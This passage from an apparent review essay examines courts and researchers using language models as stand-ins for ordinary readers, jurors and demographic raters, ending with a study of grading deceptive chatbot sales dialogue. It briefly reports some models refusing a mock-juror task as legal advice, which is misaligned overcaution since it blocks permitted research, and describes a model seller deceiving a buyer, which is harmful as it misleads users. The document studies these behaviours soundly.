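His main argument is that models learn from a wide range of ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads, and so can predict how people use words in context. They are also cheap, and a judge can publish the exact question and answer. His overall verdict was "a pretty firm 'maybe'", and he listed several risks. Models make things up, they learn little from people who are rarely online, and a judge or lawyer could keep changing the model or the question until they got the answer they wanted. He therefore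 advised trying several wordings and disclosing them all.

Newsom admitted that asking the second question might have been a mistake. It was a weak test because many things "can be considered" landscaping, whereas the insurance dispute was about whether an ordinary buyer would expect the policy to cover this job. Also asking whether the work falls outside landscaping would have shown whether ChatGPT was simply agreeing with the question's wording.

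### Later opinions

Newsom consulted chatbots again later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and received a longer sentence on the ground that he had "physically restrained" his victim. Dictionaries seldom define whole phrases, so Newsom asked several chatbots what this one meant, repeating the same question to each. The answers varied, which alarmed him at first, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they consistently required tangible force, applied through direct contact or a device. The robber had not physically restrained the cashier by that definition. The court upheld the sentence anyway because precedent required it, and Newsom concurred.

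He came to see the variation as a virtue, since people also phrase things differently. But some of the variation may reflect the model's temperature setting, and his test covered only definitions. A model could define "physically restrained" the same way every time and still give different answers about a borderline case, such as a robber who blocks the door.

In *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller (2025) notes another judicial use of a chatbot, in *Ross v. United States*, a District of Columbia Court of Appeals case about a dog in a hot car. Judge Joshua Deahl, in dissent, asked ChatGPT whether such conditions would harm a dog. He used it to check what is common knowledge, not to interpret a text. The majority did not rely on a chatbot to decide any of the three cases.

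Scher (2026) argues that a judge who relies on a model may be engaging in improper *ex parte* communication, meaning contact about a case without the parties present. If the parties submitted the model's answers themselves, each side could challenge the other's prompts, which would make it harder for anyone to keep trying prompts until one produced the answer they wanted.

### Majority patterns as evidence

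In *Majoritarian Signals*, Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026) make the broadest case for using models this way. They point out that many legal standards, such as reasonable care and ordinary meaning, depend on what most people do, expect or understand. Courts have few good ways to find this out, because surveys and experts are expensive and dictionaries go out of date. Models learn common patterns from a vast amount of text, and Hacohen and Elkin-Koren would let courts treat those patterns as evidence of shared understanding, though not as definitive answers. One of their methods is autocompletion, in which the researcher has the model continue a text and examines the words it supplies.

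A model's prejudices can show that it has learned something true about the society that produced its training text, though researchers usually treat them as a defect to remove. Early language software placed "nurse" and "librarian" close to "female" and "engineer" and "mechanic" close to "male". Such associations correlated at 0.50 with real gender gaps in employment.

That is useful, although a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. It also shows the danger, which Hacohen and Elkin-Koren acknowledge, of entrenching old prejudices. A court might want to know that most people expect a nurse to be a woman, but it shouldn't build that expectation into a standard of reasonable conduct. Majority patterns also help little when the law protects a significant minority.

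### Unstable answers and the wrong measurement

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models are not yet fit for judges to use, partly because they are unreliable. They compare the published experiments to a survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. When they re-examined their opponents' examples, they found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could change the answer, often enough to alter the outcome of a case. In the trampoline example, they trace the instability to randomness. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi has also found that models' legal judgments are highly sensitive to the prompt and the choice of model.

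They also object that even a perfectly consistent method can measure the wrong thing. A large, careful survey of cereal buyers would precisely estimate how hot they think the sun is, but it would be a bad way to learn the sun's temperature. Similarly, a model's predictions about text might not match how the relevant community reads the words.

The cereal buyers are the right people to ask what a cereal box leads shoppers to believe, so the objection doesn't apply to consumer surveys on that question. It does apply to a model used in place of the buyers, unless someone has shown that the model's answers match theirs.

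A few researchers have used a puzzle about a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park" to try to show that language models can predict how ordinary people understand a word. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, describe two methods. One asks a model what percentage of the public would call a bus, a bicycle or a stroller a vehicle. The other compares each word's embedding with that of "vehicle". Both sets of results correlated significantly with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. But a model could rank the objects correctly, with buses at the top and strollers near the bottom, and still be wrong about the borderline cases that people take to court, for example by putting bicycles at 70% when people were evenly split.

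Pruss and Allen argue that applying a legal term always involves value judgments, and that collecting public opinion does not make the result democratic, even if a model could match that opinion closely. They give the example of a Florida judge who struck down a mask mandate for public transportation in 2022 after choosing between two dictionary senses of "sanitation". A judge who consults a model has at least as much freedom, because the judge can choose the prompt.

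This argument is most persuasive for statutes, because the public elects the legislators who write them but has never voted on a chatbot's reading. It is weaker where the law already makes readers' understanding the test, as in advertising and some insurance disputes. A judge who asks how shoppers understand a label is doing what the law requires. She still needs reliable evidence of that understanding, so the first two complaints matter more in these cases.

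### A hidden contract term

Critics of these methods have also argued that nobody can check a model's legal interpretations because there is no accessible right answer to compare them with. To answer this objection, Arbel and David Hoffman, in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real signed contracts and hid a negotiated term, usually one about what happens if some event occurs. They gave readers the rest of the contract and a scenario that would trigger the missing term, and asked them to predict the term.

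Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did barely better, while experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and the language models 88%. Different models, given different prompts, kept giving the same answer, which partly addresses the complaint about instability.

Arbel and Hoffman then tested whether the models were using the contracts. When they rewrote individual terms, the predictions shifted in the direction the new wording implied, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work and one-third from the specific language. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. The models still beat every human group on the unusual terms,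 and they also did well on more than 100 other contracts.

This is strong evidence that models can predict what a contract's drafters wrote. It applies less well to real gaps, since parties sometimes leave a term out because they couldn't agree on it, an exception the two authors acknowledge. It also can't settle disputes like Snell's, because the missing term has a known answer, while the judges had no hidden definition of "landscaping" to recover. Models can be stable when the rest of the document points to one answer and still show the instability that Grimmelmann and colleagues found in contested cases.

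### A reader who is too good

The experiment also shows why a model that interprets text better can be a worse stand-in for the public. A judge working out what two companies agreed should prefer a reader who is right 88% of the time. That accuracy is a drawback when the question is whether consumers were misled, because the judge then needs to hear from the half who got it wrong.

Suppose a gym contract never states plainly that the monthly fee will rise after six months, but a careful reader could work it out from other clauses. If people and models did as well here as they did with the hidden terms, about 50% of real customers would miss the increase, compared with 12% of simulated ones. A regulator would consider 50% a serious problem but might consider 12% only a marginal one. The real numbers would depend on the contract, but using an unusually capable reader as a stand-in will tend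 to understate confusion caused by careless reading.

As Arbel and Hoffman point out, models have the advantage of processing every word without getting tired or bored. Most consumers skim, as Jaeger's mock jurors may have done. But the models don't read like lawyers, since the lawyers in the contract experiment did much worse.

Newsom and his chief law clerk, Alana Frederick, have since distinguished the ordinary *meaning* of words from people's ordinary *understanding* of them in context. They think models may offer insight into that understanding, Colorado Lawyer reports. Understanding is the right thing to measure when judging deception, but the contract experiment gives little reason to think that models interpret words as ordinary people do.

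Models' mistakes could still be useful if models made them on the same terms as people. Arbel and Hoffman could check whether models missed the terms that lay readers missed most often. If so, a regulator might be able to use a model's occasional failures to identify confusing clauses, even though models failed far too rarely to match lay readers' failure rate.

### Mock jurors and a redacted confession

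Lawyers often hold mock trials to learn how jurors might react to a case, and several companies now sell simulated jurors. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, tested whether general-purpose models could serve as mock jurors. When they let the models invent a realistic jury pool, the jurors included Michael Scott, the paper-company manager from the television comedy *The Office*, and a 102-year-old marine biologist who also worked as a DJ. Some models often refused to answer, treating the task as a request for legal advice.

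For the main test, the researchers recruited about 1,200 people online who were eligible for federal jury service. Each read about a robbery trial with two defendants, George and William. George had confessed to the police, and the researchers told participants to believe him. Depending on the version, he said he had committed the robbery with "William", with "the other person" or with a blank where the name should be. A fourth version implicated William only indirectly, through other evidence. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how much more likely the confession made them to find William guilty.

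The different wordings matter in constitutional law. If George does not testify, William's lawyer cannot cross-examine him about the confession. The Supreme Court has therefore barred confessions that name the other defendant or replace the name with an obvious blank, but in 2023 it allowed one that used "the other person" instead. The Court's reasoning depends partly on what jurors will infer from each wording.

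The researchers then gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, all since superseded, the same scenarios and each participant's demographic profile.

| Model | Average error, in points | Average lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

A negative lean means the model found the confession less damaging than people did. Claude and Gemini were more than three points apart on average, so a lawyer's choice of model could affect the result more than most of what she wanted to test.

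Harrington and Stillwell compare the models' errors with 2.03, the average distance between a person's rating and the group mean, and conclude that even GPT-4.1 did worse than real jurors. This comparison is biased against the models. Suppose three people rate a confession 4, 6 and 8. A model that always answers 6 will be off by 1.33 points on average, while a model that picks at random from the three ratings, and so perfectly reproduces the group's disagreement, will be off by 1.78. A model therefore scores better on this measure by *flattening*, the loss of variety within a group when a model plays its members. If ratings followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen people would differ by about 2.9 points on average, which is more than GPT-4.1's error.

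GPT-4.1 did flatten some groups, giving the same answer for every member. When the confession named William, it answered 9 for all 46 simulated Black jurors, all 33 jurors whose education ended with high school and all 64 with incomes from $50,000 to just under $75,000. Harrington and Stillwell think the model treated identity as a rule that determined the answer. A simpler explanation seems to be that GPT-4.1 answered 9 for almost everyone and the profiles mostly didn't affect its answers.

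Claude's results on the redacted confessions are more worrying. The researchers report average ratings by education level, and the table shows the range across levels.

| How the confession refers to William | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| "The other person" or a blank | 5.8 to 6.8 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| By name, or only indirectly | 5.2 to 6.1 | 5.3 to 5.9 |

People had little trouble guessing who George's accomplice was when William was sitting beside him as the only other defendant. In its explanations, Claude stressed that the confession didn't identify William. A judge who relied on Claude would conclude that removing the name protected William almost completely, while the human ratings suggest that it hardly protected him. Here Claude and people didn't agree even in direction. A reader who is too good at inference would be expected to connect William to the confession too readily, but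 Claude made the opposite mistake, so knowing that a model reads carefully isn't enough to predict how its answers will differ from people's.

Harrington and Stillwell trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on their human data and report much smaller errors, with some outputs statistically consistent with people's. They suggest that such models could eventually help judges apply rules of evidence and help lawyers prepare for juries in a particular town. But they had not yet set aside separate data for testing, so the model may have learned the answers to these four scenarios without learning how jurors think. They also trained it on the average or most common human answer to each question, which is a good way to teach it typical opinion but not how people disagree.

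### Five hundred invented crimes

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, used newer models on a larger scale. Wu's benchmark, JuryBench, contains 500 criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote to be controversial and a practicing lawyer checked. Each case has two possible defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who defies it. Each defendant appears with and without a courtroom statement of about 15 sentences asking for acquittal or leniency. Twelve simulated jurors, ranging from very conservative to very liberal, choose a charge or acquit, and each of 20 models plays all twelve. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the full design would produce 480,000.

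Depending on the model, between 68% and 86% of verdicts in JuryBench were the same with the defendant's statement as without it. Wu compares this to human jurors who make up their minds early, citing estimates that roughly two-thirds to four-fifths never change their first opinion. The resemblance may be superficial, because a human juror forms an impression before hearing the defendant. In JuryBench, the model gives separate verdicts from prompts with and without the statement, so it has no earlier impression to stick to.

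Some of the changes may also be due to chance. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, the statement made 7.4% of verdicts lighter and 7.0% heavier. Running the same prompt twice would show how many verdicts change without any new information.

When the defendant's statement had an effect, it often backfired. Fifteen of the 20 models gave harsher verdicts on average after hearing from the defendant, sometimes because the simulated juror treated remorse as an admission of guilt. On a severity scale from 0 to 15, the average effect ranged from 0.55 points lighter with Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points heavier with Qwen3, so a defense lawyer using these two models to decide whether her client should speak would get opposite answers.

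Wu compared the models with people on only 25 of the cases, using 12 Americans without legal training. The statements made the participants' verdicts 0.29 points harsher on average, and 16 of the 20 models also became harsher on those cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average shift was also 0.29 points, but the models ranged from 0.50 points more lenient to 0.92 points harsher. This is encouraging evidence that most of the models shift in the same direction as people, though Wu rightly doesn't present 12 people as a representative jury.

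The comparison couldn't test JuryBench's most consistent finding, that simulated jurors are more lenient after a statement from a defendant whose background suits their politics. Nearly all the human participants were politically moderate, and Wu found that they easily overlooked the defendant's background in a written survey. Wu suggests that the models process the description as if they were meeting a real person. The models may simply be using a detail that people skim past. If so, a simulated jury would exaggerate how much a defendant's background matters to human readers of the same text.

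### Verdicts without deliberation

Neither study compared models with real jurors on the same cases. The human participants in both read short texts and answered alone, without watching witnesses or discussing the evidence. Wu explicitly leaves out deliberation, and Harrington and Stillwell collected only individual ratings.

This omission matters because most American criminal juries have to be unanimous. If each of twelve jurors independently has a 70% chance of favoring conviction at the start, the chance that all twelve favor it is 0.7^12, or about 1.4%. In nearly every such trial, someone has to change sides or the jury deadlocks. Simulating jurors individually could at best estimate the first vote, but a lawyer also needs to know who is likely to persuade whom.

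Models can deliberate with each other, but there is little evidence that they do it the way people do. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok discussed a robbery charge based on a real juvenile case and unanimously acquitted the teenager. The judge in the real case had found him guilty. One trial can't show which verdict was better, and a judge's decision isn't a benchmark for a jury's. A more useful experiment would give the same recorded trial to many human mock juries and many groups of models, and compare how often a lone dissenter persuades the others.

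## Whose sense of harm a model reproduces

People disagree about what is harmful or offensive, partly along lines of race, gender and age. A company that wants several groups' views of a chatbot's answers can recruit members of each group, or it can prompt one model to respond as a member of each group, which is cheaper and can be done in an afternoon. The second method works only if the model predicts each group's views accurately. Researchers can check this for harm and offense because several datasets of human ratings include the raters' demographics.

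### Silicon samples

The method became popular through political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave the 2020 language model GPT-3 thousands of first-person backstories based on real participants in American election surveys. Each backstory listed traits such as race, age, ideology and party, and the model completed a sentence like "In 2016, I voted for". The simulated vote matched the real one in 85% of cases for the 2012 election, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. Argyle and colleagues called these simulated voters a silicon sample, and argued that a model has many biases, which correspond to different groups of people, and that a good backstory selects the right one.

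Most of those votes were easy to predict because the backstory revealed the voter's party. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans. For independents in 2020 it was 53%, barely better than a coin toss between the two candidates, though political scientists also find independents hard to predict. Ratings of harm are more like the independents' votes, because a description such as "Black woman, 30, college degree" doesn't reveal what that woman thinks of a particular joke.

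In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew poll questions with those of 60 American groups. On most topics, the models differed from the general public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback tended to widen the gap and moved the models' answers toward those of liberal, educated and wealthy respondents. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers slightly closer to that group's, but they still matched some groups poorly, such as widowed people and those aged 65 and over.

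Those models are long out of date, and personas can clearly carry some information. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a test on a European survey in which adding a country label to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

### A group as outsiders see it

A persona might also carry the wrong information. For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 Americans and studied 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then had four models from 2023 play the same groups and checked which set of answers the models' responses resembled.

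When language models answered as members of a group, their answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of that group than to members' own answers. GPT-4's response on immigration as a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see "the images of crowds at the border", which is how a sighted person might imagine blindness shaping someone's politics. The researchers also compared answers about life as a member of each group, using six measures on each of the four models. Out of 24 comparisons for each group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 for the persona with impaired vision, 16 for the non-binary persona and 23 for the White persona.

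They attribute this to how seldom online text identifies its author. When a sentence mentions blind people, its author may well be sighted. Giving the persona a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, often worked better than labeling it "Black man", probably because people's names do appear next to what they write.

This finding does not carry over directly to ratings of harm. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found no such effect when the task was to judge whether messages were toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers. But they used only three messages, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

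They also found flattening in nearly every comparison. In a hundred answers for one group, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the rating scale. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to produce gibberish before its answers became as varied as people's.

The basic training objective can't fully explain the flattening. The researchers blame it, saying it rewards a model for producing the likeliest text. But if 70% of people write "yes" in some situation and 30% write "no", a model gets its best training score by predicting 70% and 30%, not by always predicting "yes". Later training on people's preferences is a more likely cause. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) supports this, finding that general-purpose training after the first stage makes flattening worse.

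*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) presents its results as the opposite of flattening. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' answers. These results are compatible with flattening, because politics explains a larger share of the variation if a model reduces the differences within each political group. Suppose real attitudes have 1 unit of variation between political groups and 9 units within them, so politics explains 10% of the total. If a model keeps the variation between groups but cuts the variation within them to half a unit, politics explains 1 unit out of 1.5, or 67%.

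Models can also make groups too similar. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), simulated answers were often nearly the same for groups whose real answers were quite different from each other. A researcher therefore can't correct a model's errors by assuming that it always exaggerates group differences or always understates them.

### Twenty-three judges of offensive comments

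Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested personas by having 23 openly downloadable models rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails and the intimacy of tweets. People of known gender, age, race and education had already rated the same 7,210 texts on five-point scales. Each model rated every text with no persona, and again with one or two traits added to the prompt.

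The researchers compared the whole distribution of ratings, not only the average. Their score is

s = 1 − D/4,

where D is the amount of probability that has to move to turn the model's distribution into the group's, multiplied by the number of scale points it has to move. A perfect match scores 1, and distributions at opposite ends of the scale score 0. The table shows one of their examples, a Reddit comment about politicians who tell women what they can do with their bodies. Four men and four women had rated it. The scores without a persona follow from the formula.

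| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | |
| Model, no persona | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 0.76 for men, 0.64 for women |
| Model as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 0.91 for men |
| Model as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.67 for women |

Both personas improved the score, but a model's score can improve even when it gives little weight to the people who object. When playing a woman, the model put 97% of its probability on the two mildest ratings, although one of the four women had found the comment very offensive.

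Without a persona, the models matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones, and college graduates better than people with less education. Patel and colleagues found the same tilt toward graduates for reasonable amounts. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for raw models, which have only learned to predict text, and 0.047 for models tuned to follow instructions. A gap of 0.047 is like moving about a fifth of the probability one point along the scale. There was almost no gap between men and women.

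Part of the racial gap may come from the small number of raters. Each text had only about six, so the "Black raters" of a given comment might be a single person, whose rating is a poor estimate of the group's distribution. When Occhipinti and colleagues matched the number of raters in each group, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the tuned models and for most of the raw ones.

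Adding personas to the tuned models improved the fit with White people, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree, but worsened it with Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees. On average the personas seemed to have no effect, as five of the twelve improved, five got worse and two stayed the same. On offensiveness, a company that wanted Black users' views would have done better to leave race out of the prompt, because the fit with Black raters fell by 0.074 when the model played a Black person, and the fit with Black women fell by 0.087 when it played a Black woman.

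The researchers describe this as a shift toward majority groups and away from minorities. This description fits the results for race but not for education, where people with graduate degrees lost and people with only a high school education gained.

To see what went wrong, they compared how much each group's actual offensiveness ratings differ from the overall average with how much the persona shifted the tuned models' ratings. Both figures are on a scale from 0 to 1.

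| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, and the Black persona shifted the models' ratings in the same direction, though by about 50% too much. The fit still got worse, probably because the models' ratings were already about as high as Black raters' or higher, so raising them widened the gap. For women there was almost no real difference, but the persona created one, apparently reflecting an assumption that women take offense more easily.

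A persona can also bring a model's ratings closer to people's by accident, as happened with politeness. The models rated the emails 0.38 on average, while people rated them 0.58. Most personas improved the fit by raising the ratings, but only 5 of the 11 moved them in the direction in which the named group differed from everyone else.

Personas improved the raw models' match with every group, so the researchers suspect that instruction tuning causes the uneven results. But the raw models also started out further from people, so they had more room to improve. Larger models matched people better overall but responded no better to personas. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models, which outsiders cannot inspect in the same way.

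### How much a persona can add

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested personas built from every combination of the recorded traits on five small models. Agreement with people peaked at one to three traits and fell when the prompt included all of them. On toxicity, for example, a Mistral model's agreement score rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's political affiliation and whether the rater was LGBTQ. On offensiveness, race was the only trait that helped, and it helped only two of the five models.

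Some of that peak is an artifact, because the researchers plotted the best result for each number of traits, and there are 56 ways to choose three traits from eight but only one way to choose all eight. The best of 56 attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if the extra traits make no difference. Still, using all eight traits significantly reduced agreement on toxicity for most models. This is a concern for anyone using personas like Arbel's Mary Alvarez, who has about eight traits.

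Demographic traits explain little about any one person's ratings of offensiveness. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each rating as the sum of three parts: how people in general react to the text, how the rater's group differs from that, and everything particular to the rater. Across three datasets, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text. Overall agreement was 63% to 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

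Averaging makes small group differences easier to detect. If the part of a rating particular to each person has variance σ², it contributes σ²/n to the squared error of an average over n people, so with 25 people its contribution falls to a twenty-fifth. Consistent with this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that personas hardly helped models predict individual ratings but helped them predict averages. When models reasoned explicitly about the rater's background, their squared error on whole-population averages fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

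This result looks more favorable to personas than the study of 23 judges, but the two are compatible. Part of the gain came from better estimates of how people in general would react, which shouldn't depend on who is being simulated. The averages also pool all the groups, so they could hide losses like those for Black raters.

### Stereotypes rated by a British panel

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked people and models whether linking two traits reinforces a harmful stereotype. To find the links, they had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, and the researchers recorded which other traits the models supplied. They found 1,580 links that appeared at least twice as often as expected, such as Jewish characters who work in finance. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated the links from 1 to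 5, with about eight ratings per link, and the same 23 models rated them too.

Average human and model ratings correlated at 0.64. The models' ratings were only 0.11 points lower overall, but the gap varied by type of stereotype. Models underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, income, education, employment and immigration status, among others, by 0.13 to 0.31 points, and overrated the harm of gender stereotypes by 0.12. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research, so safety training may have made models more cautious about gender than about other attributes. The pattern was similar for models from American, European and Chinese developers after the researchers adjusted for each model's overall harshness.

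Even a third of a point matters near a cutoff. If a filter blocks everything that models rate 4 or higher, a stereotype about immigrants that people rate 4.1 and models rate 3.8 will get through. Models also disagreed with each other less than people did, and gave the top rating about a third as often.

The panel was 89.9% White, so the study can't show how immigrants or Jewish people would rate stereotypes about themselves. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a uniform panel because they expected a mixed one to give polarized ratings that would dilute the signal. That makes sense if the aim is a stable reference point, but a regulator would want to see the polarized ratings because they would show which groups disagree.

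### Thirty groups and a thousand images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, instead recruited a deliberately diverse set of raters. They combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities into 30 groups and recruited at least 23 people for each. After careless raters were removed, the remaining 637 people rated how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on ordinary images is probably higher, because the researchers had favored images on which earlier raters disagreed.

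Most group differences were small. A Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater 57% of the time, and a woman gave a higher score than a man 55% of the time. Such differences can still change whether an image counts as unsafe. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and averaged each panel's scores. For each of three groups (Black, Latinx and South Asian raters), between 24 and 28 of the 450 images chosen for possible bias were likely to be rated unsafe by a panel from that group but safe by a panel of raters outside it.

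They then asked a small Gemma model (4 billion parameters) to rate the images. They compared its ratings with people's using Kendall's tau, the share of image pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without a persona, tau was about 0.02, hardly better than chance. With a persona, it was about 0.23, which means the same order for roughly 62% of pairs if there are no ties. Adding example ratings left the average at 0.23, though tau rose slightly for South Asian raters, from 0.240 to 0.252, and fell slightly for Black raters, from 0.217 to 0.209.

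The jump from 0.02 to 0.23 was about equally large for every group, which makes it weaker evidence for personas than it looks. A model that had learned how Black women and White men differ would not necessarily show that pattern. The longer prompt may have improved a weak model's performance whichever persona it was given. Comparing the ratings it gave as a Black woman with those of real White men would help settle this, because if they fit the men as well as they fit Black women, the persona added nothing specific to the group.

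### When people barely agree

Group differences don't always appear. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) had 109 Americans rate 18 short stories about harms AI might cause in about five years, such as political manipulation and unemployment. Their ratings of severity, the number of people affected and plausibility did not differ significantly by gender, race or age. Ratings from OpenAI's o3-mini correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number affected and 0.62 for plausibility, and matched no group's ratings significantly better than another's.

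This result is believable because mass unemployment threatens people of every background, while a racial insult is aimed at some of them. However, the sample could have revealed only large differences, because it included about 13 Black participants, who gave roughly 80 ratings of each kind.

In an earlier set of 234 stories, with six or seven raters each, agreement among people was only 0.07. It may seem impossible for a model to match people who barely match each other. The explanation is that the model predicts averages. If ρ is the reliability of one person's rating, the reliability of an average of n ratings is

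R = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.07 and six or seven raters, R is about 0.33. The 18 stories had about 36 raters each, so R would be 0.73 if agreement on them was equally low. The highest correlation we could expect from a perfect model is the square root of R, about 0.85, so 0.79 is close to the limit. With only 18 stories, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Even a perfect model of the average would correlate with a single person's ratings at only about 0.26, the square root of 0.07.

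A simulated average can therefore be accurate and still describe almost nobody. It is good enough for ranking harms, which is roughly how Barnett and colleagues use it when they compare policies by how much each lowers the severity rating. It can't support the claim that "people consider this severe", because there is hardly any shared view. If a judge needs to know whether reasonable people could differ, agreement of 0.07 is much better evidence than the average.

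A model's agreement with itself does not show that it agrees with people. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the safety of 43,050 prompts labeled with demographic details. GPT-4o's ratings had a reliability of 0.87 and changed little with the demographic details, which Naseem and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But they did not compare them with human ratings. The ratings may have changed little just because GPT-4o failed to adopt the personas it was given.

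### Claims aimed at the old, the young and the ill

The FTC judges a claim aimed at children, the elderly or the ill by how that group would understand it, so a model's agreement with the general public doesn't show that it can judge such a claim. Overall accuracy can hide a large error for a small group. If a group makes up 12% of a sample and the model's ratings are one point too low for its members but accurate for everyone else, the overall average is off by only 0.12.

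These groups also have the least evidence. The raters in the study of 23 judges were between 18 and 69. The oldest band in the image study starts at 44, so it groups people in their forties with people in their eighties. Santurkar and colleagues looked at people aged 65 and over, but no model matched their opinions well. The persona with impaired vision is the closest any of this work comes to a patient.

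Suppose a regulator asks a model to play an 80-year-old reading an advertisement for a memory supplement. If the model treats age as it treated gender in the offensiveness ratings, it will portray the reader as more gullible than average, whether or not real 80-year-olds are. The regulator could then condemn an honest advertisement. The regulator would miss a misleading one if the persona were instead less gullible than real 80-year-olds.

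Anyone who offers such a simulation should therefore show that its judgments match those of real members of the target group. The match should be closer than when the same model has no persona, and closer than when it plays someone else, such as a 40-year-old. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the longer prompt rather than the persona's age.

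## Automated grading of deceptive model outputs

Chatbots produce far more conversations than people can read, so researchers who study deception often have another model grade them in one of two ways. Suppose a chatbot selling a house tells a buyer that the house has a garage when it doesn't. An *informed grader* gets the conversation and the facts, and decides whether the chatbot deceived the buyer. A *simulated listener* gets only the conversation and estimates what the buyer now believes, which the researcher compares with the facts. The simulated listener stands in for someone answering a consumer survey. US advertising law judges a claim by its effect on consumers, so the simulated listener's task is closer to the legal question, though its answers are harder to check.

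### Five ways to score a sales pitch

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, tried both jobs on conversations between pairs of models. In the four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, a charity worker asks someone to give up a $2 bonus, and two players bargain over books, hats and balls that they value differently. The seller, the nutritionist and the charity worker each know five relevant facts, which they can state, deny or leave out.

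Three of the scores come from a grader that knows the facts and reads each of the speaker's messages, and two come from a simulated listener. To see which score best matched human judgment, the researchers had 20 people rate 60 of the conversations (15 from each task) on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). The last column gives the approximate 95% interval for a sample of 60 conversations.

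| Score | What it measures | Correlation with people | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of messages the grader thinks the speaker meant to deceive with | 0.672 | 0.50 to 0.79 |
| Deception rating | Average deceptiveness of the messages, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 | 0.39 to 0.73 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages with deliberately false information | 0.609 | 0.42 to 0.75 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change, in any direction | 0.738 | 0.60 to 0.84 |
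| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs move | 0.788 | 0.67 to 0.87 |

Belief misalignment ranked first, but its lead over deceptive regret is too small to trust with 60 conversations. Its lead over the direct rating is larger and probably real. This is a concern for the most obvious way to use a model judge, which is to ask it how deceptive a text is.

The direct rating had two disadvantages, though. The prompt asked whether the speaker's message was intended to deceive, while the human raters may have been judging its effect. The researchers also averaged the ratings over all of the speaker's messages. If a seller tells one outright lie in ten messages, and the grader gives the lie a 5 and every other message a 1, the average is only 1.4. A person reading the whole conversation might well rate it very deceptive. A single rating of the whole conversation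 could have done much better.

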